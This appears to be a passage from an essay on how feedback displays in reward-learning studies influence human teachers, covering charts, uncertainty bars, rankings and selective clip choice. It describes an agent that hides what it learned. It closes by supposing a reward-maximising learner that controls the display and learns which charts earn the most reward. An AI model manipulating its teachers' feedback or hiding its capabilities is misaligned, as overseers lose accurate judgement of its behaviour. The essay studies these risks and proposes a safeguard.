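One test of whether a method is acceptable is whether it would still work on a teacher who knew exactly how it worked. The performance chart should pass, because it shows accurate information that she has good reason to care about. The reactive agent is more doubtful, because it hides what it has learned, and a teacher who found out that it had a better move available might well feel tricked. The uncertainty bar falls in between. It was accurate and the instructions explained it, but a teacher who realised that any key press would shrink it might have stopped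 trying to shrink it.

Passing this test is not always enough. A ranking is also honest, and people know that it appeals to their wish to beat their relatives. This is part of the fun in a museum, but in a product that people use every day, the same ranking could keep them rating for longer than they would choose to on reflection.

It also matters whether the designer changes how much feedback people give or what the feedback says. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately changed people's answers. They defend this by saying that they changed only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That distinction is easy to maintain in their experiments because the researchers told people what each coin and move was worth. People who bring their own goals may not be able to separate the two as easily. For example, a passenger who likes the longer coastal road, but has learned to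 mark down every route that isn't the shortest, might give answers that no longer reflect what she wants.

Even when a display is accurate, whoever selects what it shows can influence the viewer's judgement. The software in *Assessing Policy Updates* searched for the board that would best reveal the difference between two policies. A company that wanted users to accept an update could just as easily search for the board on which the new policy looked best, without faking any of the clips it showed.

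In all these studies, people designed the displays and the bad moves. But a learner that maximises future human reward has its own incentive to influence the teacher. If it controlled the display, it could learn by trial and error which charts and clips earn the most reward. A simple precaution is to keep the display outside the learner's control.
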